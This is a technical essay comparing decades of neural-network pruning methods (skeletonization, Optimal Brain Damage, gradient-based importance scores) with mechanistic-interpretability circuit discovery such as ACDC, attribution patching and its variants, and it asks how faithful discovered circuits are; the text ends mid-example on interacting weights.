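# What decades of network pruning research imply for the faithfulness of discovered circuits

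## What pruning and circuit discovery have in common

Network pruning means removing parts of a trained neural network while trying to keep its performance. Engineers have done this since the late 1980s, mostly to make networks smaller and reduce the computation needed to run them. Circuit discovery is newer and comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which computations inside a network produce its behaviour. A researcher picks one narrow task the network can do, removes every part that doesn't seem to matter for it, and offers what remains, the circuit, as an explanation of how the network does the task.

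Pruning and circuit discovery use many of the same methods, but for different purposes. An engineer who prunes a network needs the smaller one to perform well, whether or not it works the way the original did. An interpretability researcher needs the circuit to work the way the original does, because a circuit that reaches the same answers differently doesn't explain the original. Since 1988, pruning researchers have been finding ways that scoring and removing parts of a network can go wrong, and much of what they have found bears on how far anyone should trust a circuit.

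### The parts of a network

A neural network is a calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. In a simple network, the input passes through layers of units, called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products and puts the sum through a fixed function. The result is the neuron's activation, which changes from one input to the next while the weights stay the same.

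Training sets a network's weights by repeatedly shifting all of them slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are over a set of examples. The direction comes from the gradient, which gives how fast the loss would change if each weight moved a little.

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. A final step turns these logits into probabilities. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position, and every component reads from that stream and adds its output back to it. Attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones. MLP layers, which are small networks of neurons, transform the information at a single position.

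Much of the circuit literature is about GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with twelve layers, each of which has twelve heads and one MLP, for 144 heads in total. Since the heads and MLPs all write to the same stream, each one can influence every later one. Researchers draw each possible influence as an edge. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) counts roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, treating a head's query, key and value inputs as three separate destinations. There is no single correct way to divide the model into parts, and splitting the heads and MLPs further would give a far larger graph.

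### Pruning as a way to understand networks

The idea that pruning might make a network intelligible dates back to the earliest pruning research. In 1988 Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, complained that when you open up a neural network "all you can see is a big pile of goo". They proposed training the network, scoring each unit by how much the error would rise without it, deleting the lowest-scoring unit, retraining, and repeating. They hoped to describe the remaining network with a few minimal "rules", and they were willing to give up some accuracy to do so. They wrote that a simple network that is right on 95% of cases may be preferable to a complex one that is right on all of them.

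In one of their examples, a network has four on/off inputs, A to D, and must switch its output on when A and B are both on, or when all four are off. With two hidden units, training produces one unit for the rule and one for the exception. Over 100 training runs, the rule unit had an average relevance score of 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17. Removing the exception unit leaves a network that is simple to describe ("on if A and B") and correct on 15 of the 16 inputs. But that description is wrong for the original network, which also gets the sixteenth input right and has a dedicated unit for it.

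In Mozer and Smolensky's train problem, a network must tell eastbound toy trains from westbound ones using seven features. Either of two pairs of features is enough: a long car and a triangular load, or an open car and white wheels. An ordinary trained network uses nearly all seven inputs, because six of them correlate somewhat with the answer. Mozer and Smolensky trimmed the inputs to two, and in all 100 runs the remaining inputs were one of the two sufficient pairs. Random trimming would leave a sufficient pair 9.5% of the time (two pairs out of 21). The pruning succeeded completely, but the result doesn't explain what the original network was doing, because that network relied on almost every input and nothing about the task favours one pair over the other. Mozer and Smolensky did not claim that it did. They were looking for the minimal features needed to describe the category, which depend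 on the trains and not on the network.

*Second order derivatives for network pruning* (Hassibi and Stork, 1992) also shifts from explaining a network to explaining its data. It introduced a more careful scoring method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, and tested it on the MONK's problems, three small artificial classification benchmarks. The method cut networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 with no loss of accuracy. Hassibi and Stork argued that the pruned networks were simple enough for existing rule-extraction methods to recover the logical rules that had generated the data, which might answer the common complaint that neural networks are unintelligible. But recovering those rules shows what a good network for the dataset could compute, and Hassibi and Stork did not test whether the 58-weight network computed it that way before pruning.

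Three decades later, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) judged in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that progress towards interpretability through pruning had been limited. They then proposed a method that removes edges from a trained network until only the important ones remain.

### The steps, and the standard test case

Researchers most often try such methods on indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose the task because it has an obvious algorithm, which is to find the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other. GPT-2 small does the task well. It ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, with an average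 gap of 3.56 between the two logits. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives practical reasons why the task remains in use. The answer is a single token, which makes scoring easy, and experimenters can freely vary the names, places and templates.

Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven groups by function. Some heads detect that a name has occurred before. Others, the S-inhibition heads, steer attention away from the repeated name. The name mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output. The researchers left the MLPs in place, so the circuit describes only the attention heads.

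They got there by hand, following a routine that Conmy and colleagues later wrote down and partly automated. You choose a behaviour, prompts that bring it out, and a metric for it, then decide how finely to divide the model. Next, in activation patching, you overwrite one activation with the value it takes on a different prompt, rerun the model, and see how far the metric moves. You then remove whatever makes no difference. Khadka aptly calls this last stage "Prune to the circuit".

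| Step | Pruning | Circuit discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the parts | Weights, neurons or attention heads | Heads, MLPs, or the edges between them |
| Score them | Estimated rise in the loss without the part | Measured or estimated change in the output on the task's prompts |
| Remove some | Lowest scores first, in one cut or many | Lowest scores first, in one cut or many |
| Fill the gap | Usually zero | Zero, an average, or the value from another prompt |
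| Judge the remainder | Accuracy or loss, against size | Closeness to the full model's output, against size |

Pruning and circuit discovery also share methods. Conmy and colleagues compared their algorithm, ACDC, with two existing methods for finding subnetworks. Subnetwork Probing uses gradient descent to learn a mask, a set of on/off switches for the network's parts. Head Importance Score for Pruning ranks attention heads and keeps the top few. To make the head-ranking method find circuits, the team had to do little more than replace the removed parts' activations with activations from altered prompts instead of zeros.

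Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) call their circuit-finding step pruning in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. Then, for each of 20 simple tasks, they learned a mask that kept the smallest set of parts able to reach a target loss. Their circuit for closing a string with the matching quotation mark is small enough to draw in full, with 12 nodes and 9 edges.

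### Matching the output and matching the mechanism

An engineer can stop at the last row of the table, but a circuit researcher has to go further. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit. F(M) is the full model's average logit difference on IOI, and F(C) is the circuit's when it runs alone, with everything outside it replaced by averages.

A circuit is faithful if |F(M) − F(C)| is small. For the 26 heads the gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task, including spares. The test is whether F(C without K) stays close to F(M without K) for every set of parts K inside the circuit. A circuit is minimal if it has no idle parts, meaning that removing any given part matters once some set of other parts has been removed.

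Faithfulness in this sense is behavioural, meaning that it compares outputs. An explanation needs mechanistic faithfulness, meaning that the circuit's parts do the same thing in the full model as they do when the circuit runs alone. A circuit can have perfect behavioural faithfulness and no mechanistic faithfulness, and an example with only two parts is enough to show this.

Suppose a model outputs whatever number x it receives, by adding the outputs of two parts. Part A outputs x. Part B reads both x and A's output, and outputs x minus A's output. On the input 5, A outputs 5 and B outputs 0, so the total is 5. If we remove A by setting its output to 0, B outputs 5 minus 0, and the total is still 5. B alone therefore matches the full model on every input, even though in the full model B always outputs 0 and A produces the entire output.

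A alone also matches the model perfectly and has the mechanism right, but it leaves out the spare. The completeness test detects this omission because, when A is deleted from both the circuit and the model, the circuit outputs 0 while the model outputs 5. But B alone fails the test by the same margin, so the test shows that each circuit is missing something without showing that A is the part that produces the model's output.

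GPT-2 small contains something close to part B. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named backup name movers, now copied the name. The change is less clear-cut than in the toy example, since four of the eight backups already behaved much like name movers before the knockout. Still, a search that kept the backups and dropped the name movers could score well while attributing the copying to the wrong heads.

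A better faithfulness score does not mean a better circuit. Wang and colleagues also built a naive circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer. Its gap to the full model was 0.1, smaller than the 0.46 of the circuit they endorsed, but it was much easier to prove incomplete. The endorsed circuit looked complete under random deletions, but a greedy search for damaging ones found sets where circuit and model differed by 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Nobody can check every subset, because 26 heads alone have about 67 million. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) calls completeness the closest available proxy for a shared algorithm, but sets it aside because it is computationally intractable.

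Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, raises the same worry about transcoders, which are simplified stand-ins trained to imitate a layer of a model. A transcoder can match the layer's outputs but compute them differently, just as different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list. In Olah's example, the original layer computes absolute values. If one particular input makes up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learns a feature that fires on that input and outputs its answer, though the original layer has no such feature. Olah presents this as an informal note with low confidence, but the example is persuasive. The difference matters in practice because a transcoder with the wrong mechanism may stop matching the model on unfamiliar inputs. A circuit has less freedom to go wrong because it keeps the original weights, but part B shows that it can still get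 the mechanism wrong.

When a researcher replaces everything outside a circuit, the parts inside receive values they would not normally receive and compute something new from them. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this context distortion. The paper compares circuits of equal size from four discovery methods to test whether the usual faithfulness score identifies the one that better reproduces the model's answers on fresh prompts. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better score reproduced the answers less well. Some of these disagreements probably arise because the score compares whole probability distributions, while the check compares only final answers. But restoring selected signals from the intact model reversed 96 of 100 persistent errors chosen for the test, which is difficult to explain if the altered inputs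 were harmless.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Conmy and colleagues say their work differs from pruning because they are not trying to make models faster and because the compressed networks they find reflect the circuits models use. The second reason is a claim about the result, and the procedure does not guarantee it. Their main evidence for it is agreement with circuits found by hand, which they themselves describe as not fully reliable.

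Pruning and circuit discovery differ in procedure, however, which limits what pruning results can prove about circuits. Pruning usually deletes weights, which changes the network for every input, whereas circuit discovery usually overwrites activations or edges and can leave in place whatever a part contributes equally on all prompts. Pruning also tries to preserve everything the network was trained to do, while a circuit has to preserve only one narrow behaviour and can therefore be tiny. For a task about comparing years, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges. A pruning algorithm therefore won't necessarily find a circuit. *APP* (2025) reports that FLAP, a standard pruning algorithm, could not find minimal circuits by itself, although running it first reduced the computation needed for a circuit search by up to 93%.

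After finding a subgraph, circuit researchers guess what each part does and test the guess. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes repeated rounds of this. Pruning has no counterpart to this step, and the automated circuit discovery methods leave it to people. Wang and colleagues, for example, used the weights to check that name mover heads copy names. The input name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. This evidence does not depend on how the circuit performs on its own, so it can support a mechanism in a way the faithfulness score cannot.

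The largest difference between pruning and circuit discovery is retraining. Mozer and Smolensky retrained after every cut, and Optimal Brain Surgeon adjusts all the remaining weights each time it deletes one. The remaining parts can then take on new functions, so a pruned and retrained network is poor evidence of how the original worked. Circuit discovery normally leaves the weights unchanged, which avoids this problem. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) is an exception. It retrains a model to concentrate a behaviour in fewer parts, keeping a cut only if task accuracy and general text prediction hold up. On IOI this gave a circuit of 24 heads, 17 of them with roles already documented, while a comparable circuit in the original model needed 61 heads, 36 of them undocumented. The smaller circuit is far easier to read, but it belongs to the retrained model. Senthil Kumar reports that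 it still tracks the original model's predictions, and that it predicts the original's errors better than a circuit from the untouched model with the same number of edges in 10 of 11 settings. These comparisons cover only outputs, which can stay correct while the computation changes, as in the 1988 train problem, where the network kept giving the right answers while retraining ended its reliance on five of its seven inputs.

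## First-order importance scores, from unit relevance to attribution patching

The surest way to measure how much a part matters is to remove it and rerun the network. That takes at least one run per part, and large models have too many parts for this to be practical. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model, on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Most researchers therefore estimate the effect of a removal from the gradient. A backward pass, the calculation from output to input that training also uses, gives the gradient for every part at once. Today's formula is almost the same as the one from 1988, and some of its failures were already visible then.

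### A gate on every unit

Mozer and Smolensky first explained why a unit's weights are a poor guide to its importance. The effects of large outgoing weights can cancel. The units that receive them may be near saturation, where more input barely changes the output. Or the unit may have nearly the same activation on every example, in which case a constant could replace it. What one really wants to know is how much worse the network does without the unit, so they defined the relevance of unit i as

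ρᵢ = E(without unit i) − E(with unit i),

where E is the error on the training set. Measuring this directly takes a full pass through the training set for every unit.

To estimate it more cheaply, they put a gate α on each unit, a number that multiplies the unit's output on its way to the next layer. At α = 1 the network is unchanged, and at α = 0 the unit is gone, so relevance equals E(α = 0) − E(α = 1). The derivative ∂E/∂α at α = 1 gives the rate at which the error changes as the gate begins to close. If that rate held all the way down to 0, the total change would be the rate times the distance travelled, which is −1. Hence

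ρᵢ ≈ −∂E/∂αᵢ, evaluated at αᵢ = 1.

This is a first-order estimate because it uses the slope at the starting point and ignores any curvature between there and zero. The gates are a notational device and never have to close. One backward pass gives the derivatives for all of them.

Mozer and Smolensky compared estimated with true relevance in a small network with four inputs, where input A alone determined the answer. Inputs B and C only correlated with it, at 0.6 and 0.2. The network's weights followed the correlations (3.15 for A, 1.23 for B and 0.83 for C), although the true relevance was 5.36 for A and close to zero for the other inputs. The estimate also singled out A, but gave it only 0.46, less than a tenth of the true figure. An estimate like this is good enough for choosing which input to delete first, but it would be much less reassuring if the inputs had been close in importance.

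### Why squared error reversed the ranking

The scores depended heavily on the error measure. In the rule-plus-exception network, the rule unit scored 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17 when the error was the sum of absolute differences between outputs and targets. When Mozer and Smolensky used squared differences, as was usual in training, the scores fell to 0.029 and 0.033, and the exception unit looked slightly more relevant than the rule unit.

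The slope of a squared error is proportional to the remaining gap between the output and the target. Suppose the target is 1 and the output is already 0.99. Removing a unit might send the output to −1, raising the squared error from 0.0001 to about 4. But the slope at 0.99 is only 0.02, so the gradient predicts hardly any damage. The last pattern the network learns always has the largest remaining gap, which gives its unit an inflated share of the score. The ranking therefore depended on how completely the network had learned each pattern rather than on what each unit did. Mozer and Smolensky instead computed relevance from absolute gaps, because the slope of an absolute gap stays the same size however small the gap becomes. They still trained the network on squared gaps.

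Closing a unit's gate has the same effect as shrinking all its outgoing weights together, so the gate derivative is a sum over those weights, Σ w × ∂E/∂w. Training drives each ∂E/∂w towards zero. At an exact minimum of the training loss, a first-order score based on that loss would therefore give every unit a relevance of zero, including units essential to the network.

### From units to attention heads

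In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016), Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues at NVIDIA pruned image-recognition networks by removing feature maps, the grids of activations that the networks' filters produce. VGG-16, one of their test networks, has 4,224 of them. If h is a part's output and α its gate, the next layer receives αh, and the chain rule gives ∂E/∂α = h × ∂E/∂h at α = 1. The gate derivative is therefore activation times gradient, and their score is the absolute value of that product.

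Molchanov and colleagues observed that the signed product averages to zero across examples after enough training. Optimal Brain Damage, an earlier pruning method, had for this reason dropped the first-order term and relied on curvature. Molchanov and colleagues kept the term but took its absolute value on each example before averaging. If the product is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, the average absolute value is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. The score then measures how strongly a part affects the loss on individual examples. This is a sensible way to rank parts, but it no longer estimates how much the average loss would rise if a part were removed.

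Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) brought the score to transformers in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* They put a gate on each attention head and took the expected absolute derivative of the loss with respect to the gate, which they noted is equivalent to Molchanov's score. Conmy and colleagues later adapted this head-ranking method to find circuits. Michel and colleagues tested it on an English-to-French translation model and on BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to judge how one sentence relates to another. Removing the lowest-scoring heads first, they could cut 20% of the heads from the translation model and 40% from BERT without noticeably hurting performance, but performance dropped sharply when they removed more.

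They also tried removing heads in the order of their measured effects, found by deleting each head on its own. Oddly, the gradient estimate gave better results than these measurements. The measurements were changes in translation quality or accuracy, and most were tiny. Of the 96 heads in one part of the translation model, only eight made a statistically significant difference when removed alone, and in four of those eight cases the translations improved. A ranking of the other 88 by such small differences is probably very noisy, while the gradient responds to changes in the loss that accuracy doesn't register.

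### Attribution patching is the gate derivative

Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching in 2022 as a fast substitute for activation patching. Let a be a part's activation on the original prompt, a′ its activation on an altered prompt, and M the metric. Activation patching measures M(a′) − M(a). Attribution patching estimates that difference as

(a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a,

with the gradient evaluated at a. Now set a′ to zero. The expression becomes −a · ∂M/∂a, which by the chain rule is −∂M/∂α at α = 1. If M is the error, this is Mozer and Smolensky's estimate of relevance. If M is something that should be high, such as the logit difference, damage shows up as a negative number instead of a positive one, and nothing else changes.

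The match also holds when the part's activation is replaced with its value from another prompt instead of zero. The gate then blends the two activations, so the part outputs a′ + α(a − a′), which equals its normal activation a at α = 1 and the other prompt's activation a′ at α = 0. The derivative at α = 1 is (a − a′) · ∂M/∂a, which is again the attribution score with its sign reversed. Kramár and colleagues cite Molchanov's paper as one source of the expansion. *MINAR* (2026), which adapts circuit discovery to networks that process graphs, draws a parallel with input times gradient, an older method for explaining individual predictions. The calculation takes one line of code in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026).

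*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applies attribution patching to edges. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, multiplies the change in the sending part's output by the gradient at the receiving part's input. It then sorts the edges by absolute score and keeps the top k as the circuit. Scoring every edge in the model takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts. EAP recovered the circuit better than ACDC on two of three tasks whose circuits people had already found by hand, even though ACDC actually patches the edges it tests.

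Syed and colleagues then found that accurate estimates did not explain why EAP had outperformed other methods. On a small model that completes Python documentation, they compared the attribution scores with the results of actual patching. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and the scores overestimated effects by about a factor of two. For the worst outliers, they moved the activation gradually from its original value to its altered one and found that the metric changed less and less along the way, so the initial slope overestimated the total change.

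So a poor estimate of patching outperformed a method that does the patching. Perhaps recovering a circuit only requires ranking the largest effects near the top. Or the hand-found circuits, which Syed and colleagues call imperfect, may be too loose a standard to separate good scores from mediocre ones. In either case, overlap with a known circuit is weak evidence that the scores are right.

### Saturation

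Suppose the metric is M = min(a, 1) and the part's activation is a = 3. Removing the part takes M from 1 to 0, so its true effect is 1. But M is flat at a = 3, so the gradient is 0 and the score is 3 × 0 = 0, the same score as a part that isn't connected to anything.

The standard remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope over the path from 0 to 3. The slope is 1 between 0 and 1, and 0 between 1 and 3, so the average is 1/3. Multiplying this by the distance of 3 gives the correct change of 1. The method works for any smooth or piecewise linear curve, because adding up the slope along a path gives the total change. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) applied integrated gradients to circuit discovery as EAP-IG.

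Researchers usually average over only a few points. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) run EAP-IG with five in *EAP-GP*. In the toy example, five evenly spaced points would fall at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. Only the first is on the slope, so the estimate is 3 × 1/5 = 0.6, which is better than 0 but still 40% too low. EAP-IG also moves the whole network along the path from one input to the other, whereas the toy calculation moves a single part and holds the rest fixed. Moving the whole network at once saves much computation, but the sum may not equal the effect of patching that one part.

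Saturation is common in attention. A head compares a query from the current position with keys from earlier ones, and the softmax function turns the results into proportions that add up to one. If a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change to the query does almost nothing, while a large change could redirect its attention completely. In the 12-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open language models, Kramár and colleagues found that many of the important parts that attribution patching missed were queries and keys in saturated heads. Patching them changed the head's attention substantially, but the gradient-based estimate of the effect was small.

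A metric's slope can also be zero before anything is removed. This happens with KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which Conmy and colleagues recommended for comparing a circuit's predictions with the full model's. Before any removal, the two sets of predictions are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its slope is zero in every direction. Syed and colleagues point out that attribution patching can't work with such a metric, because every part gets a score of zero. This is an extreme case of the 1988 squared-error problem, in which the network had almost reached its targets, because the full model is now its own target and matches it exactly.

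Syed and colleagues avoided the problem by using metrics such as the logit difference. EAP-IG can use KL divergence because most points along its path lie away from the unmodified run, and the slope at those points is no longer zero. *Beyond Patching* (2026) presents this as an advantage, since the score is then based on the same quantity researchers later use to judge the circuit. This probably does produce circuits that do well on that test, but a good result is weaker evidence for a circuit when the same quantity was used to select it.

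### Effects that cancel

Suppose a head raises the logit difference by 2 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half. Its average effect is 0, although it matters on every prompt. Taking absolute values before averaging gives 2 instead. Michel and colleagues called this step crucial, and Kramár and colleagues also use it for attribution patching. But Kramár and colleagues define the true effect by taking the absolute value after averaging, so even gradient estimates that were exact on every prompt would give this head a score of 2 when the target is 0. The score measures the average size of the head's effect on individual prompts, while the target measures how far the head shifts the average logit difference.

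For explaining a model, the typical prompt seems the better guide, since a circuit ought to contain whatever the model uses. But absolute values hide whether a part helps or harms. Zhang and colleagues found that enlarging a circuit sometimes lowered its performance, and suggested that using absolute scores had added harmful edges. An engineer would want to remove such edges, as anyone using the translation model would want to remove the four heads that made it worse, but a circuit researcher has to keep them if the full model uses them. For this reason, Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit keeps the heads that push against the right answer.

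Effects can also cancel within a single prompt. A part influences the output directly and through later parts that take its output as input, and these two effects may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a true total of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.99 = 0.01, and the part falls to the bottom of the ranking. Kramár and colleagues examined three neurons whose effects attribution patching had badly underestimated. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total, compared with a median of 0.77 among parts with any direct effect, which is consistent with cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so its underestimate must have had another cause.

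### Repairing the estimate

Kramár and colleagues' method, AtP\*, makes two changes to attribution patching. For queries and keys, it recomputes the softmax exactly with the patched value and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. To deal with cancellation, it runs one backward pass per layer with the gradient through that layer blocked, then averages the absolute scores. Blocking a layer can reveal an effect that cancels out when the gradient flows through all of them.

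AtP\* was tested on Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters by counting the runs needed to find the components with the largest true effects and confirm them by actual patching. Plain attribution patching needed fewer runs than methods that patched components one by one or in groups, and AtP\* needed fewer still. On a prompt about cities and countries, most of the gain for attention came from recomputing the softmax. Blocking layers helped less when results were averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tended to be specific to one prompt.

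Kramár and colleagues also use the scores more cautiously than EAP does. They treat the scores as a shortlist, then actually patch the highest-ranked parts and discard any that don't matter. Next, they patch random groups of the remaining parts to put a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be. EAP takes the top k edges as the circuit without checking them, so any error in the scores carries over into the result.

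Zhang and colleagues designed EAP-GP to address a weakness of EAP-IG. For one edge in the IOI task, they found that the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the straight path, so several of the five points contributed almost nothing. EAP-GP instead builds its path step by step, each time moving the activation in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its output with the altered activation. They tested it on six tasks in three sizes of GPT-2. With 97.5% of the edges removed from GPT-2 small, which leaves about 800, the IOI circuits recovered 56.9% of the full model's performance with EAP, 62.4% with EAP-IG and 80.1% with EAP-GP. The runs took 12.6, 49.7 and 232.5 seconds, respectively. The gain was smaller on the task of comparing years, where EAP already reached 96.3% and EAP-GP reached 99.8%.

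It is less clear that EAP-GP's scores are better estimates. The method multiplies the average gradient along a winding path by the straight-line change in activation, and this product may not equal the true effect, however many points the method uses. In the toy example, a path whose points all fell between 0 and 1 would give an average slope of 1 and a score of 3, three times too high. Despite EAP-GP's large gain on IOI, all three methods recovered the heads and edges of the hand-found circuit about equally well, and EAP-GP started out slightly behind. Zhang and colleagues caution that this comparison may be unfair, because the role of the MLPs in that circuit is ambiguous. On the year task, where the hand-found circuit includes MLPs, EAP-GP did recover more of it.

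*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) changes the backward pass. Many activation functions in transformers multiply their input by a factor that depends on that input. RelP holds this factor fixed during the backward pass, as well as the scaling factor in the model's normalisation layers. In effect, it replaces the slope at the current point with the slope of the line from the origin to that point. For M = min(a, 1) at a = 3, that line has a slope of 1/3, so the score is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is correct and takes only one backward pass. The result is again an approximation across many layers and with replacement values other than zero.

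Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both kinds of score with real activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models. These are the correlations for four of them, rounded to two decimals, with attribution patching first and RelP second:

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
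| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

For the MLPs of GPT-2 large, attribution patching was no better than guessing, while RelP was highly accurate. The improvement was much smaller in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, which matters because most people would like to apply circuit discovery to larger models. On subject–verb agreement in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps and took a fraction of the compute to find. However, users of RelP must choose suitable rules for each type of model.

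A high correlation can hide a serious error about a single component. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) also studied IOI in GPT-2 small, using a somewhat different metric. Head L4H11 had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching underestimated it by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, so a cut-off at twenty heads would have excluded it. Attribution patching got the other nineteen right, so its ranking was excellent overall, but an explanation of the model based on it would have lacked one of the most important heads.

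Zhang and Wang measured such errors for 14 combinations of model and task, in models of up to 9 billion parameters. In each case, they averaged the error over the five parts with the largest true effects and expressed it as a share of the full range of effects. For attribution patching, the error ranged from 7% to 69%. Integrated gradients with ten steps, applied to one head at a time, reduced it from 18.1% to 3.3% for IOI in GPT-2, but only from 51.7% to 40.6% for factual recall in Gemma-2-2B. The remaining error is puzzling, because averaging along a single part's own path should converge on the true effect. Zhang and Wang's correction, which adds curvature to the estimate, left almost the same error, 40.7%. Either both methods need many more steps on this task, or something other than curvature explains the gap between the estimated and measured effects.

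Zhang and Wang's results also suggest that AtP\* fixes only a small part of the problem. Most of the curvature comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, and very little comes from the patched component's own activation function. The curvature in the full network was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Recomputing a single softmax, as AtP\* does, would leave most of that curvature in place, although Zhang and Wang did not compare AtP\* or RelP. Integrated gradients does account for the whole network, but they estimate that applying it to each head separately takes about 25 days of GPU time per task for models of 8 billion parameters or more.

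Even a perfect estimate would only give the effect of removing one part while the others stay in place. Take again the two-part model in which A outputs x and B supplies whatever A leaves missing. On the input 5, raising A's output by 1 lowers B's by 1, so the gradient for A is zero all along the path and integrated gradients gives A a score of 0. Real patching also gives 0, because B takes over when A is removed. B scores 0 as well, since its output is already 0, so neither part of a working model appears to matter. The layer-blocking step in AtP\* would give A a score of 5, because it cuts the route through B that cancels A's direct effect. But AtP\* then checks A by actually patching it, which would leave the output unchanged, so A would be discarded as a false positive.

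## Second-order importance scores and the interactions they measure

Better single-part scores can't solve the problem of the two-part model, because the effect of removing both parts depends on how they interact. Pruning researchers faced the same problem in 1989 and turned to second derivatives, which measure how the slope changes as the network changes. Some second derivatives describe a single part, and others describe how removing one part alters the effect of removing another.

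### Optimal Brain Damage

In 1989 Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, set out to predict how much the error E would rise if they deleted some of a network's weights. If each weight uᵢ changes by δuᵢ, the Taylor series for the change in error is

δE = Σ gᵢ δuᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢ δuᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼ δuᵢ δuⱼ (over all i ≠ j) + higher-order terms.

The gᵢ are the entries of the gradient, and the h values are the entries of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. A diagonal entry hᵢᵢ measures how the slope for weight i changes as weight i changes. An off-diagonal entry hᵢⱼ measures how that slope changes as a different weight j changes, which is how the two weights interact.

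Their network had about 2,600 adjustable parameters, and its Hessian therefore had about 6.5 million entries, which were very difficult to compute. Le Cun and colleagues simplified the problem with three assumptions:

- Training has reached a minimum of the error, so every gᵢ is zero.
- The error is close to quadratic, so the higher-order terms are negligible.
- Deleting several weights costs the sum of what each deletion costs alone, so the off-diagonal terms drop out.

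Deleting weight k means changing it by −u_k, and what remains of the series is the score

s_k = h_kk u_k² / 2.

One extra backward pass computes all the h_kk, using about as much compute as a gradient. A small weight can score higher than a large one if the error curves sharply enough as that weight changes. As in Mozer and Smolensky's method, retraining follows each round of deletions.

Le Cun and colleagues tested the method on a network that read handwritten digits from US zip codes. Deleting weights in order of score raised the error significantly less than deleting the smallest weights first, and random deletion raised it too much to plot on the same graph. The sum of the scores also predicted the rise in error well until they had deleted about 800 of the 2,578 parameters, or roughly 30%. After that the error rose faster than predicted, which they attributed to the neglected interactions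 and higher-order terms, since these matter more once larger weights are deleted. The interactions catch up partly because there are so many of them. Deleting 800 weights involves 800 diagonal terms but 319,600 pairs.

With retraining, the network kept almost the same performance after about 1,500 parameters were deleted. Between 800 and 1,500 deletions, retraining made up for damage that the scores no longer predicted. Circuit researchers usually remove much more than this without retraining. ACDC, for example, kept 68 of 32,000 edges. The comparison is loose, because most edges probably do little for any one narrow task, but it isn't safe to assume that separate scores still add up after removals on that scale.

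Le Cun and colleagues also used the scores to prune an earlier 10,000-parameter network by hand, and found they could remove its entire second-to-last layer. Whether the layer seemed important depended on the metric, because removing it raised squared error tenfold on the training set and by half on the test set, but reduced the share of test digits the network misclassified.

### Two weights that interact

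A unit with two inputs is enough to show what the third assumption leaves out. Suppose the unit outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, each input has an average square of 1, and the product of the two inputs averages 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. Let the error be the average squared gap between the unit's output and the output it had after training. The Hessian is then

H = [[2, 1.8], [1.8, 2]].

This error is quadratic and its gradient is zero at the trained weights, so two of the three assumptions hold exactly. If both weights have size 1, each has a score of 2 × 1² / 2 = 1, whatever its sign. Optimal Brain Damage therefore predicts that deleting both will raise the error by 2. The true increase is 1 + 1 + 1.8 × w₁w₂.

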